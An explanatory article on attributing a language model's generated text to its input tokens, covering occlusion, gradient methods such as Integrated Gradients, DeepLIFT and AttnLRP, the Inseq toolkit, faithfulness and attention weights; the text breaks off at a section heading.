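# Explaining Generated Text by Its Input Tokens: Gradient and Attention Attribution and the Inseq Toolkit

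## What does it mean to trace a generated text back to its input?

Input attribution explains a neural network's output by scoring the pieces of its input. For a language model, the pieces are words or parts of words, and each piece's attribution score measures how much it contributed to one chosen output. Engineers use these scores to find out why a model gave a wrong answer, or whether a translation system chose "he" because of an occupation in the same sentence. Researchers first developed these methods for classifiers, which return a single label for each input. A model that generates text returns a sequence, and much of the difficulty of attribution arises because each generated word becomes part of the input for the next.

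### How a language model produces text

Language models operate on tokens, which are words or word-parts from a fixed vocabulary. A token is usually a whole word in English, but often only part of one in other languages. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for *Trägheit*. A token's score is therefore not always the score of a word that a reader would recognise.

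Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, then

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A token's probability can thus rise because its own logit went up or because the logits of its rivals went down.

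A decoding rule then picks one token, for instance the most probable, appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the context "So long and thanks for" gives *all* a probability of 0.44 and *the* a probability of 0.33. Once *all* has joined the context, *the* stands at 0.77. The tokens that the model has already generated are the prefix. With $x$ for the original input and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix at step $t$, the probability of a whole output is a product of single steps:

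$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each factor is a classification with the vocabulary as its set of labels and an input that grows by one token at each step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) builds on the observation that any method for explaining a classifier can also explain one generation step.

### Inside one layer

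Nearly all large language models are transformers, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer first replaces every token with its embedding, a learned vector (512 numbers in the original model), and supplies information about the token's position. Each position's vector then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to it. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

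A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately, and the attention block brings in information from other positions. Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of the transformer chapter points out that attention is the only component that does this. Any effect one token has on another must therefore pass through attention, which makes it a tempting way to explain the model's output.

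An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at position $j$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the keys at all permitted positions and adds up the value vectors in proportion to the match:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

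Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the dot products from growing too large. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1, and the weights for one position $i$ sum to 1. The condition $j \le i$ prevents a position from drawing on tokens that come after it. The matrix $W_O$ maps the head's result back to the width of the residual stream, and the model then adds it to the stream.

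Through one head, position $j$ therefore contributes $\alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O$ to position $i$, which is an attention weight multiplied by a vector whose norm may be large or small. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use this form in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* because it makes each contribution a separate term in a sum. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into the logits.

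### Source, prompt and prefix

The transformer of Vaswani and colleagues was a translation system with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source text, and each position can attend to every other. The decoder generates the translation token by token. Each decoder layer has one attention block over the decoder's own prefix and a second whose queries come from the decoder and whose keys and values come from the encoder's output. In an encoder-decoder model, the source text and the prefix therefore reach the prediction by different routes, so their scores fall into two separate groups.

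Most current language models are decoder-only, so the same attention blocks process the user's prompt and the prefix as one sequence. The boundary between them is just a position in that sequence, and whoever computes the attribution has to keep track of it.

### From one score per token to a matrix

For a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, attribution is a single computation that gives each token of the review a score. For text generation, *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), which presents an open-source Python library for attributing generated text, describes the result as a matrix $A_{ij}$ that holds the importance of every input $i$ for every generated token $j$. The computation has to run again at each step, and each new token is added to the inputs for the next step.

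The table below is an invented attribution matrix for the translation of "The cat drinks cold milk" into German, with each word treated as one token. The scores in each column add up to 1.

| Input token | Die | Katze | trinkt | kalte | Milch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (source) | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| cat (source) | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| drinks (source) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
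| cold (source) | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| milk (source) | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Die (prefix) | | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Katze (prefix) | | | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| trinkt (prefix) | | | | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| kalte (prefix) | | | | | 0.22 |

The first column gives the scores for *Die*. Only the five source tokens have scores there because the model had not generated anything yet. "The" has the highest score, 0.46, but "cat" has 0.36, which makes sense because a German article agrees in gender with its noun and *Katze* is feminine. In the fourth column, for *kalte*, "cold" accounts for half and "milk" for 0.22, presumably because the adjective ending depends on the gender of *Milch*, which the model has not yet generated. By the fifth column, the inputs include four prefix tokens, which together account for 0.38. Each step adds a column to the matrix, and each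 generated token except the last adds a row, which produces the staircase of blanks at the lower left. Each row shows how much one input token contributes to each generated token. Scores from real methods need not be shares like these, and many methods allow negative scores for tokens that made the output less likely.

The prefix rows are the hardest to interpret. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) considers a model that translates "The dog is black" as *Le chien est noir*. A method that scores every available input may correctly attribute *noir* mostly to *Le chien est*, because those words make an adjective likely at that point. But someone who wants to know where the meaning of *noir* came from needs the answer "black".

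Nguyen measured the effect on 120 trivia-style questions, using a gradient method and a model that answered in at most 16 tokens. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the question hardly mattered. The remedy is to decide beforehand which inputs may receive a score. An analysis of the prompt's influence, for example, keeps the generated prefix in the model's input at its actual value but gives it no share of the attribution. This choice probably matters more for longer outputs. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) reports that early tokens depend strongly on the prompt and later ones depend increasingly on the text the model has generated, although the prompt keeps a measurable share throughout.

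### Three ways to fill in the numbers

Sarti and colleagues sort attribution methods into three families. Gradient-based methods compute how much a tiny change in each token's embedding would change the output. Internals-based methods use quantities the model already computes, especially attention weights. Perturbation-based methods remove or replace input tokens and record how the output changes.

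Occlusion is the simplest perturbation method, and it needs no access to the inside of the model beyond its output probabilities. The Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group, gives the procedure. Run the model on the full input and note the probability of the token in question. Delete or mask one input token, run the model again and note the new probability. The drop is that token's score:

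$$A_i = P(y_t \mid \text{full input}) - P(y_t \mid \text{input without token } i)$$

Suppose the translation model gives *Milch* a probability of 0.80. If deleting "milk" lowers it to 0.15, "milk" scores 0.65, and if deleting "The" lowers it to 0.79, "The" scores 0.01.

The drawback is the amount of computation. Filling the small matrix above cell by cell takes 35 altered runs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 200 would take about 220,000, or only about 1,200 if the implementation keeps the answer fixed and scores all of it in one pass per deletion.

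It is also unclear what running the model "without" a token should mean. A sentence with a gap in it is an unusual input, so the change in the model's output reflects both the missing information and the oddity of the gap. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same idea, scoring a prompt token by how much its presence raises the probability of the whole response. This requires the probability of the response given all the other prompt tokens, which the paper notes language models do not output directly. They only output probabilities for the next token given everything before it, so a further calculation is needed.

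### Faithfulness and plausibility

The score of 0.36 connecting *Die* with "cat" will seem right to anyone who knows German, but that doesn't show that the model relied on "cat". It might have produced *Die* merely because so many German sentences begin that way, in which case the correct score for "cat" would be near zero, even if that looked odd. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) insists on distinguishing plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computed.

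In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that seems reasonable but is false. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021), in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*, add that an unfaithful method can hide the biases behind a prediction and so lead people to trust the prediction more than they should.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality can measure only its plausibility. They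 also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and therefore loses information, and they propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

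### Other things that go by the name of attribution

Two neighbouring fields use the same word for different questions. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, complain that the term is overloaded and give each sense a name. Contributive attribution looks for the training documents that influenced an output. Corroborative attribution looks for a source that supports the output, as a citation does. If a model states that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, the first search might turn up an astronomy page from the training data, and the second any reliable reference work, whether or not the model ever encountered it. Input attribution concerns neither. It takes the trained model as given and scores the tokens of this particular prompt and prefix. (Some researchers also speak of component attribution, which scores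 parts of the network such as single neurons.)

Citations are the easier of the two to confuse with input attribution, because in many systems the cited documents are in the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine fetches passages and the model cites them in its answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes whether a source could support a claim from whether it caused the model to make that claim. Checking the passage's text can show whether it could support the claim, but not whether it caused it.

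Khan and Bhuyan (2026) showed how far the answers can diverge in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. A seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the model again. The answer stayed the same, but the model now cited the cartoon summary, even though the Ledger passage was still in the prompt. Citations moved to the passage with the planted words in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a fourth set drawn from the web. These rates measure how often four planted words can move a citation, which is not quite the same as how many of the original citations were unfaithful. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's citation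 reliably identifies the passage its answer came from.

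## How do gradients give each input token a score?

A language model is a long series of arithmetic steps, almost all of which have derivatives. A forward pass computes the output from the input. A backward pass applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, which gives the derivative of one output number with respect to every input number at once. Developers train neural networks this way, so the software already exists. A single backward pass covers the whole prompt and the prefix, whereas occlusion must rerun the model for each token it removes.

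There is nothing halfway between "milk" and "cat" in a vocabulary, so gradient methods vary the embeddings instead of the tokens. Let $F$ be the target function, meaning the output quantity to explain, such as the logit of *Milch*. Let $e_i$ be the embedding of input token $i$. The gradient for that token is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}$$

The gradient $g_i$ is a vector with one entry for each entry of the token's embedding. Its length $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is the fastest rate at which $F$ can change when the embedding moves slightly in any direction, and it commonly serves as the token's saliency score. The method began in image recognition. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that scored each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its red, green and blue values.

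Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input token's embedding, so a token can score high without having helped to produce the output.

### When the output has stopped changing

A function of two plain numbers shows the difference:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether the words "superb" and "delightful" appear in a film review, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Let the model's score for "positive" be $f = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$, so either word alone gives the maximum score of 1. When both are present, the sum is 2 and the score is still 1. Changing either input slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 for both words, even though removing both would lower the score to 0.

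This is called saturation. The inputs have pushed the output onto a flat stretch, where the slope no longer reflects how the output reached its value. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network with the same behaviour to show that perturbation fails too. Deleting "superb" leaves $f(0,1) = 1$, so occlusion also gives each word a score of 0.

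Input × Gradient is the simplest attempt to measure contribution. If $F$ were a straight line, its slope at the current input would tell us how far the output would fall if every input went to zero:

$$F(x) - F(0) \approx \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Each term of the sum becomes the score of one input. For $F = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are 3 and −2, which is correct. Unlike the length of a gradient, these scores have a sign. For the film review, the scores are $1 \times 0 = 0$ for both words. The method treats the slope at one point as if it stayed the same all the way down to zero.

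The scores can also jump when the input changes slightly. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU applied to $x - 10$. At $x = 9.99$, the output and the score of $x$ are both 0. At $x = 10.01$, the output is only 0.01, but Input × Gradient assigns 10.01 to $x$ and −10 to the constant.

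### Adding up the slopes along a path

A slope at one point is not enough, so Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed to collect slopes all the way from a baseline to the input. The baseline $x'$ is an uninformative reference input, here $(0,0)$. Integrated Gradients moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line and averages the gradient along the way:

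$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the point at fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ is $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the sum is $2\alpha$. The function's slope in each direction is 1 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5 and each word gets a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, which equals $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. As $\alpha$ grows, $F$ changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. The integral of this rate from 0 to 1 is the total change in $F$, and the integral of each term is one input's score, so the scores sum to the total change.

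Completeness alone does not determine the scores because, as Wang and colleagues observe, there are infinitely many ways to divide a prediction among many inputs so that the parts add up correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice with further requirements. One is that an input should get a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. Another, implementation invariance, is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same scores, even if they are built differently. Ordinary gradients meet this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative whatever the intermediate steps.

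Several methods still qualify because the path need not be straight. Switching on "superb" before "delightful" gives "superb" a score of 1 and "delightful" a score of 0, and the opposite order reverses the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Averaging the scores over all orders also treats such inputs equally. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

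The two rules give the same scores for the film review, but not in every case. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, Integrated Gradients gives the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, whereas the Shapley value gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between them somewhat subjective, which seems fair because $x_1$ limits the result, but without $x_2$ the output would also be 0.

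A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points. With 5 steps, two of the five points in the example lie on the rising part, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 25 steps, each word gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the number of steps is too small. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

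That system used a recurrent network to translate "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German. The scores linked *und* mostly to "and" and *Morgen* mostly to "morning". The method was also tested on a model that sorted questions about tables by the kind of answer they needed. The model sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer, but it also treated the irrelevant word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no answer.

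### Choosing the baseline

Integrated Gradients scores are relative to a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the scores. If the baseline for the film review is $(1,0)$, with "superb" already present, both words score 0 because the output never changes. If the baseline is $(0.5, 0)$, "superb" scores 0.17 and "delightful" 0.33. Each set of scores is correct for its own baseline. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing the baseline by asking what the differences should be measured against.

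For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Unlike a black image, which is a valid picture, a zero vector doesn't correspond to any word. They defend this choice by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes a zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They also recommend checking that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself rather than its difference from the baseline output.

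An alternative baseline is a real token, such as a padding or unknown-word token. The model can at least receive it as input, but the token may have a meaning of its own, or may have appeared so rarely in training that its embedding is nearly arbitrary. Averaging over several baselines avoids relying on any single one. Shrikumar and colleagues used shuffled copies of each DNA sequence as baselines.

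A baseline can blank out only part of the input. Because the formula multiplies by $(x_i - x'_i)$, any token whose baseline equals its actual embedding scores exactly zero. We can therefore carry out Nguyen's remedy for self-attribution by keeping the generated prefix at its real value in both the input and the baseline, which attributes the entire change in output to the prompt tokens.

### Half a word

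An embedding table might contain 50,000 vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions, so a straight line from zero to the vector for "milk" almost certainly passes through none of the others. Halfway along the line, the vectors for "milk" and all the other words in the sentence are half their usual length. The model was not trained on inputs like this. Its gradients there are well defined, but they describe its behaviour on inputs that no text can produce.

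Normalisation layers can add a numerical problem. They divide a vector by a measure of its size, so an embedding scaled to a hundredth of its original size comes out almost the same as the original. In a model that normalises embeddings before the first attention block, much of the change in output may therefore occur very close to the zero baseline, before the first of 20 or even 100 equal steps. The completeness check would show that part of the change is missing.

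Discretized Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a path that stays near real words. It searches for words whose embeddings lie near the path between the baseline and the input word, then shifts each embedding just enough that every coordinate keeps moving in the same direction. The shifted points are still not exactly words, but they lie much closer to the embeddings the model was trained on. The scores now depend on which neighbours the search picks.

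Sequential Integrated Gradients also moves embeddings along a straight line, but only one token at a time. To score "milk", it moves just that token's embedding from the baseline to its actual value and leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so most of the input is real text at every step. It then does the same for the next token. Inseq added the method in version 0.5.0, according to its release notes.

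There is a price, which follows from completeness. Summed over the entries of its embedding, the score of a single token on its own path must equal

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with token } i \text{ replaced by its baseline})$$

This is an occlusion score, which takes two forward passes and no gradients. It therefore has the same weakness as occlusion. In the film review, moving either "superb" or "delightful" from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 1 does not change the output, so both words score 0 again. Sequential Integrated Gradients differs from occlusion only in how it divides the score among the embedding's entries, which matters if the final score is not a plain sum.

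### Differences in place of slopes

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, deals with saturation in one backward pass. It runs the model on the input and on a reference input, records the activation of every neuron in both runs, and works with the differences. For a function of one variable, it replaces the derivative with a multiplier, the change in output divided by the change in input:

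$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

This is the Rescale rule. Linear layers keep their ordinary weights, and multipliers combine along the network as derivatives do in the chain rule.

A network can compute the film-review function as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. Between the reference $(0,0)$ and the input $(1,1)$, the value inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore $-1/-2 = 0.5$, whereas the derivative at the input is 0. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so each word gets $(-1) \times 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.5$, as with Integrated Gradients. The artificial jump also disappears, since $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ now gives $x$ a score of 0.01 at $x = 10.01$.

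*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) reports that, under certain conditions, the Rescale rule with a zero reference gives the same result as Input × Gradient. Those conditions have to exclude constant terms, because the network in the film review example contains a constant 1, and there the Rescale rule gives 0.5 while Input × Gradient gives 0.

DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule in general. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks computing the same function can therefore receive different DeepLIFT scores. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also covers only functions of a single variable. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, both of which depend on the input, so a Transformer needs further rules.

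GradientSHAP returns to ordinary gradients and replaces the evenly spaced steps with random ones. It draws a baseline from a collection, picks a random point on the line between that baseline and a slightly noisy copy of the input, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between the two ends. The score is the average over many draws. Without the noise, this estimates

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

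*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes this quantity, Expected Gradients, as Integrated Gradients over a distribution of baselines. The scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output at the baselines.

For the film review with $(0,0)$ as the only baseline, a draw from the first half of the line gives each word a score of 1, and a draw from the second half gives each word 0. Each word's average score approaches 0.5, with a typical error of 0.05 after 100 draws. Despite the "SHAP" in its name, the method follows straight lines rather than orderings of the inputs. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ from a zero baseline, it gives the same answer as Integrated Gradients, not the Shapley value.

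### Passing relevance back through a Transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as an amount to hand back. It starts with the logit, divides it among the neurons that produced it, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. In a linear layer, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{w_{ji}\, x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

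Here $R_j$ is the relevance that has reached neuron $j$, $z_j$ is that neuron's value, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 4 and 2 to a neuron whose value is 6 and whose relevance is 3, they receive relevances of 2 and 1. Constants also receive a share of the relevance.

Shrikumar and colleagues note that, for networks of linear layers and ReLUs, this is equivalent to Input × Gradient up to a scaling factor. It also fails on the film review, where it assigns all the relevance to the constant 1 and none to the words.

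Transformers need rules for attention and normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies these two components as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its solution, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the value vectors. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues objected that this leaves out part of the attention mechanism, and they derived a rule for each operation in the mechanism.

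For a matrix product, such as attention weights times value vectors, AttnLRP splits the relevance of each individual product equally between its two factors. For normalisation, it passes relevance through unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant. An ordinary linear approximation at the current input would assign nearly all the relevance to a constant term and leave almost none for the tokens. For the softmax, with inputs $z_i$, outputs $s_i$ and relevance $R_{s_i}$ arriving at each output, the rule is

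$$R_{z_i} = z_i \Big( R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j} \Big)$$

Activation functions with one input and one output also pass relevance through unchanged. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the procedure as the input multiplied by a gradient, with changed local rules in the backward pass. The procedure therefore takes about as much computation as Input × Gradient.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method in two ways. For LLaMA 2 with seven billion parameters, they replaced the input tokens once from highest to lowest score and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL, they counted how often the highest-scoring token fell inside the annotated answer to a reading-comprehension question. Higher values are better in every column.

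| Method | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions | Flan-T5, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

Input × Gradient is barely better than chance on LLaMA 2, and Integrated Gradients does well on Mixtral but very poorly on Flan-T5. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the poor results to noise in the gradients of deep networks. AttnLRP has the best score in each column, although a method that weights attention by gradients ties with it on Flan-T5. The question columns are weaker evidence because their scores are based on the assumption that the model relied only on the annotated answer, as Achtibat and colleagues concede.

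*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the rule for products is flawed because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the equal split gives the factors scores of 6, 6 and 12 when the product is computed as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. Setting any factor to zero lowers the result by 24 in either order. The paper also compares two simplified attention networks that differ only in the order of multiplication, both trained to recognise handwritten digits. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at 0.79, while those of Integrated Gradients agreed perfectly.

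They also compared the methods with leave-one-out, a form of occlusion, on BERT, an encoder model they had trained to classify text. On short film-review sentences, AttnLRP correlated with leave-one-out at 0.22 and CP-LRP at 0.52. On full reviews, the figures were 0.25 and 0.26. Integrated Gradients had essentially no correlation with leave-one-out on either. It is hard to rank the methods from these results because leave-one-out gives two words scores of zero when they make the same point, which is common in film reviews, so a method could disagree with it and be right. The results also come from a classifier, not a model generating text.

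Several later papers address limitations of LRP. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) observes that early implementations for Transformers applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feedforward networks. *Revisiting LRP* adds relevance for position information, which earlier rules leave out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that the software already records to compute gradients, aiming to make it work on any architecture.

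*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares several of these methods with a newer, learned one, but applies them to attention heads and feedforward blocks instead of input tokens. On a measure where higher is better, Input × Gradient scored 0.14 on each of four arithmetic tasks. Integrated Gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, AttnLRP between 0.72 and 1.19, and the learned method between 1.26 and 1.89. It is an open question whether the learned method would have the same advantage on input tokens.

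### Saturated attention

The softmax inside an attention head can saturate just as the film-review score does. Suppose a head gives two positions raw attention scores of 8 and 0. The softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. The slope of that weight with respect to its raw score is $0.9997 \times 0.0003$, or about 0.0003, so Input × Gradient estimates that lowering the score from 8 to 0 would reduce the weight by about 0.003. The weight would actually fall by about 0.5, to 0.5.

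AttnLRP's softmax rule gives the same small number. If a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight, the rule passes 0.003 to that weight's raw score, and a constant term absorbs the rest. You et al. describe a related failure when several raw scores are large but similar. The weights then look evenly spread and their slopes hardly distinguish the inputs, although removing one input could have a large effect.

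In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from earlier work that saturated softmaxes in attention layers can make gradient attributions, which are local, unrepresentative of more global measures. They do not measure how large this effect is. The calculation above shows why a gradient can understate the effect of ablation, which means removing part of the input or the model.

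The problem affects only the route through the attention weights. The gradient through the value vector passes at almost full strength when the weight is near 1, so high gradient scores can still be informative. For example, Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to trace how a small language model closes an angle bracket. Removing the two components with the largest positive attributions lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.046. A low score is much weaker evidence, because the token may not have mattered or its influence may have saturated.

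### From a vector to one number

The film review had one number per word, but an embedding has hundreds or thousands, and each method produces a score for every entry. Suppose a token's embedding is $(1, -2)$ and its gradient is $(2, 1)$. Input × Gradient gives the scores $(+2, -2)$. Their sum is 0, while their L2 norm, the vector's length, is $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.83$. A second token with scores $(-1, -1)$ has a sum of −2 and a norm of 1.41. The first token is twice as important as the second if measured by the norm, but the sums indicate that it made no net difference and that the second pushed the output down.

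For Integrated Gradients, the sum is better justified than the norm. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, and taking norms destroys completeness. The norm also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. If we rotate the axes of the embedding space so that one of them points along the first token's embedding, and adjust the model's weights to match, the model behaves exactly as before. The embedding becomes $(2.24, 0)$ and the gradient $(0, 2.24)$. Both products are then 0, so the norm drops from 2.83 to 0, while the sum stays at 0.

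For plain saliency, however, the sum of the gradient's entries has no particular meaning, because the axes are arbitrary. The gradient's length has the clear interpretation given earlier and does not change when the axes are rotated.

Inseq has used the norm by default for all its gradient methods since version 0.3.3. It then rescales the scores to add up to 1 at each generation step. The release notes cite evidence that the norm is empirically faithful on Transformers, and state that scores are now always positive, even for Integrated Gradients. The two tokens above would appear as 0.67 and 0.33, so a reader could easily think the second supported the output when it had worked against it.

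### Forward and backward passes

The table gives the cost of explaining one generated token, along with the scores for the film review.

| Method | Film review | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input × Gradient | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, $m$ steps | 0.5, 0.5 | $m$ | $m$ |
| Discretized Integrated Gradients, $m$ points | depends on the path | $m$, plus a search for nearby words | $m$ |
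| Sequential Integrated Gradients, $n$ input tokens | 0, 0 | $n \times m$ | $n \times m$ |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GradientSHAP, $s$ draws | about 0.5, 0.5 | $s$ | $s$ |
| AttnLRP | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

AttnLRP needs a second forward pass if the software saves memory by recomputing intermediate values instead of storing them, a technique called checkpointing.

The advantage of gradients over occlusion can shrink or disappear for long outputs. One forward pass over a finished text gives the probabilities of all its tokens, but computing the gradient of each probability takes its own backward pass. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, filling the attribution matrix takes 200 backward passes with saliency and 20,000 with Integrated Gradients at 100 steps. Occlusion takes at least about 1,200 forward passes.

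## Do attention weights show which tokens mattered?

Attention weights require no extra computation, because the model already computes them at every step. They also look like an explanation, since each head's weights are positive and add up to 1.

People began to read them this way in machine translation. Earlier neural systems squeezed the whole source sentence into one vector, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector $h_j$ for each source word and gave the decoder a new weighted average for each word of the translation:

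$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ as a grid, with the English source words along one side and the generated French words along the other. They took such grids to show which source positions were more important for each generated word. For "European Economic Area", the largest weights run in reverse order because French puts *zone* ("area") first. For *l'homme* ("the man"), the weights for *l'* fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the article depends on the noun.

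However, $h_j$ comes from a recurrent network that reads the sentence word by word in both directions. $h_j$ therefore summarises the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words around position $j$, so a large weight on position $j$ is not necessarily a large weight on word $j$. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles compared attention weights with the output of fast-align, a traditional tool for matching words between languages. They found that the alignments given by attention may match neither the tool's output nor intuition.

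### The same prediction from different weights

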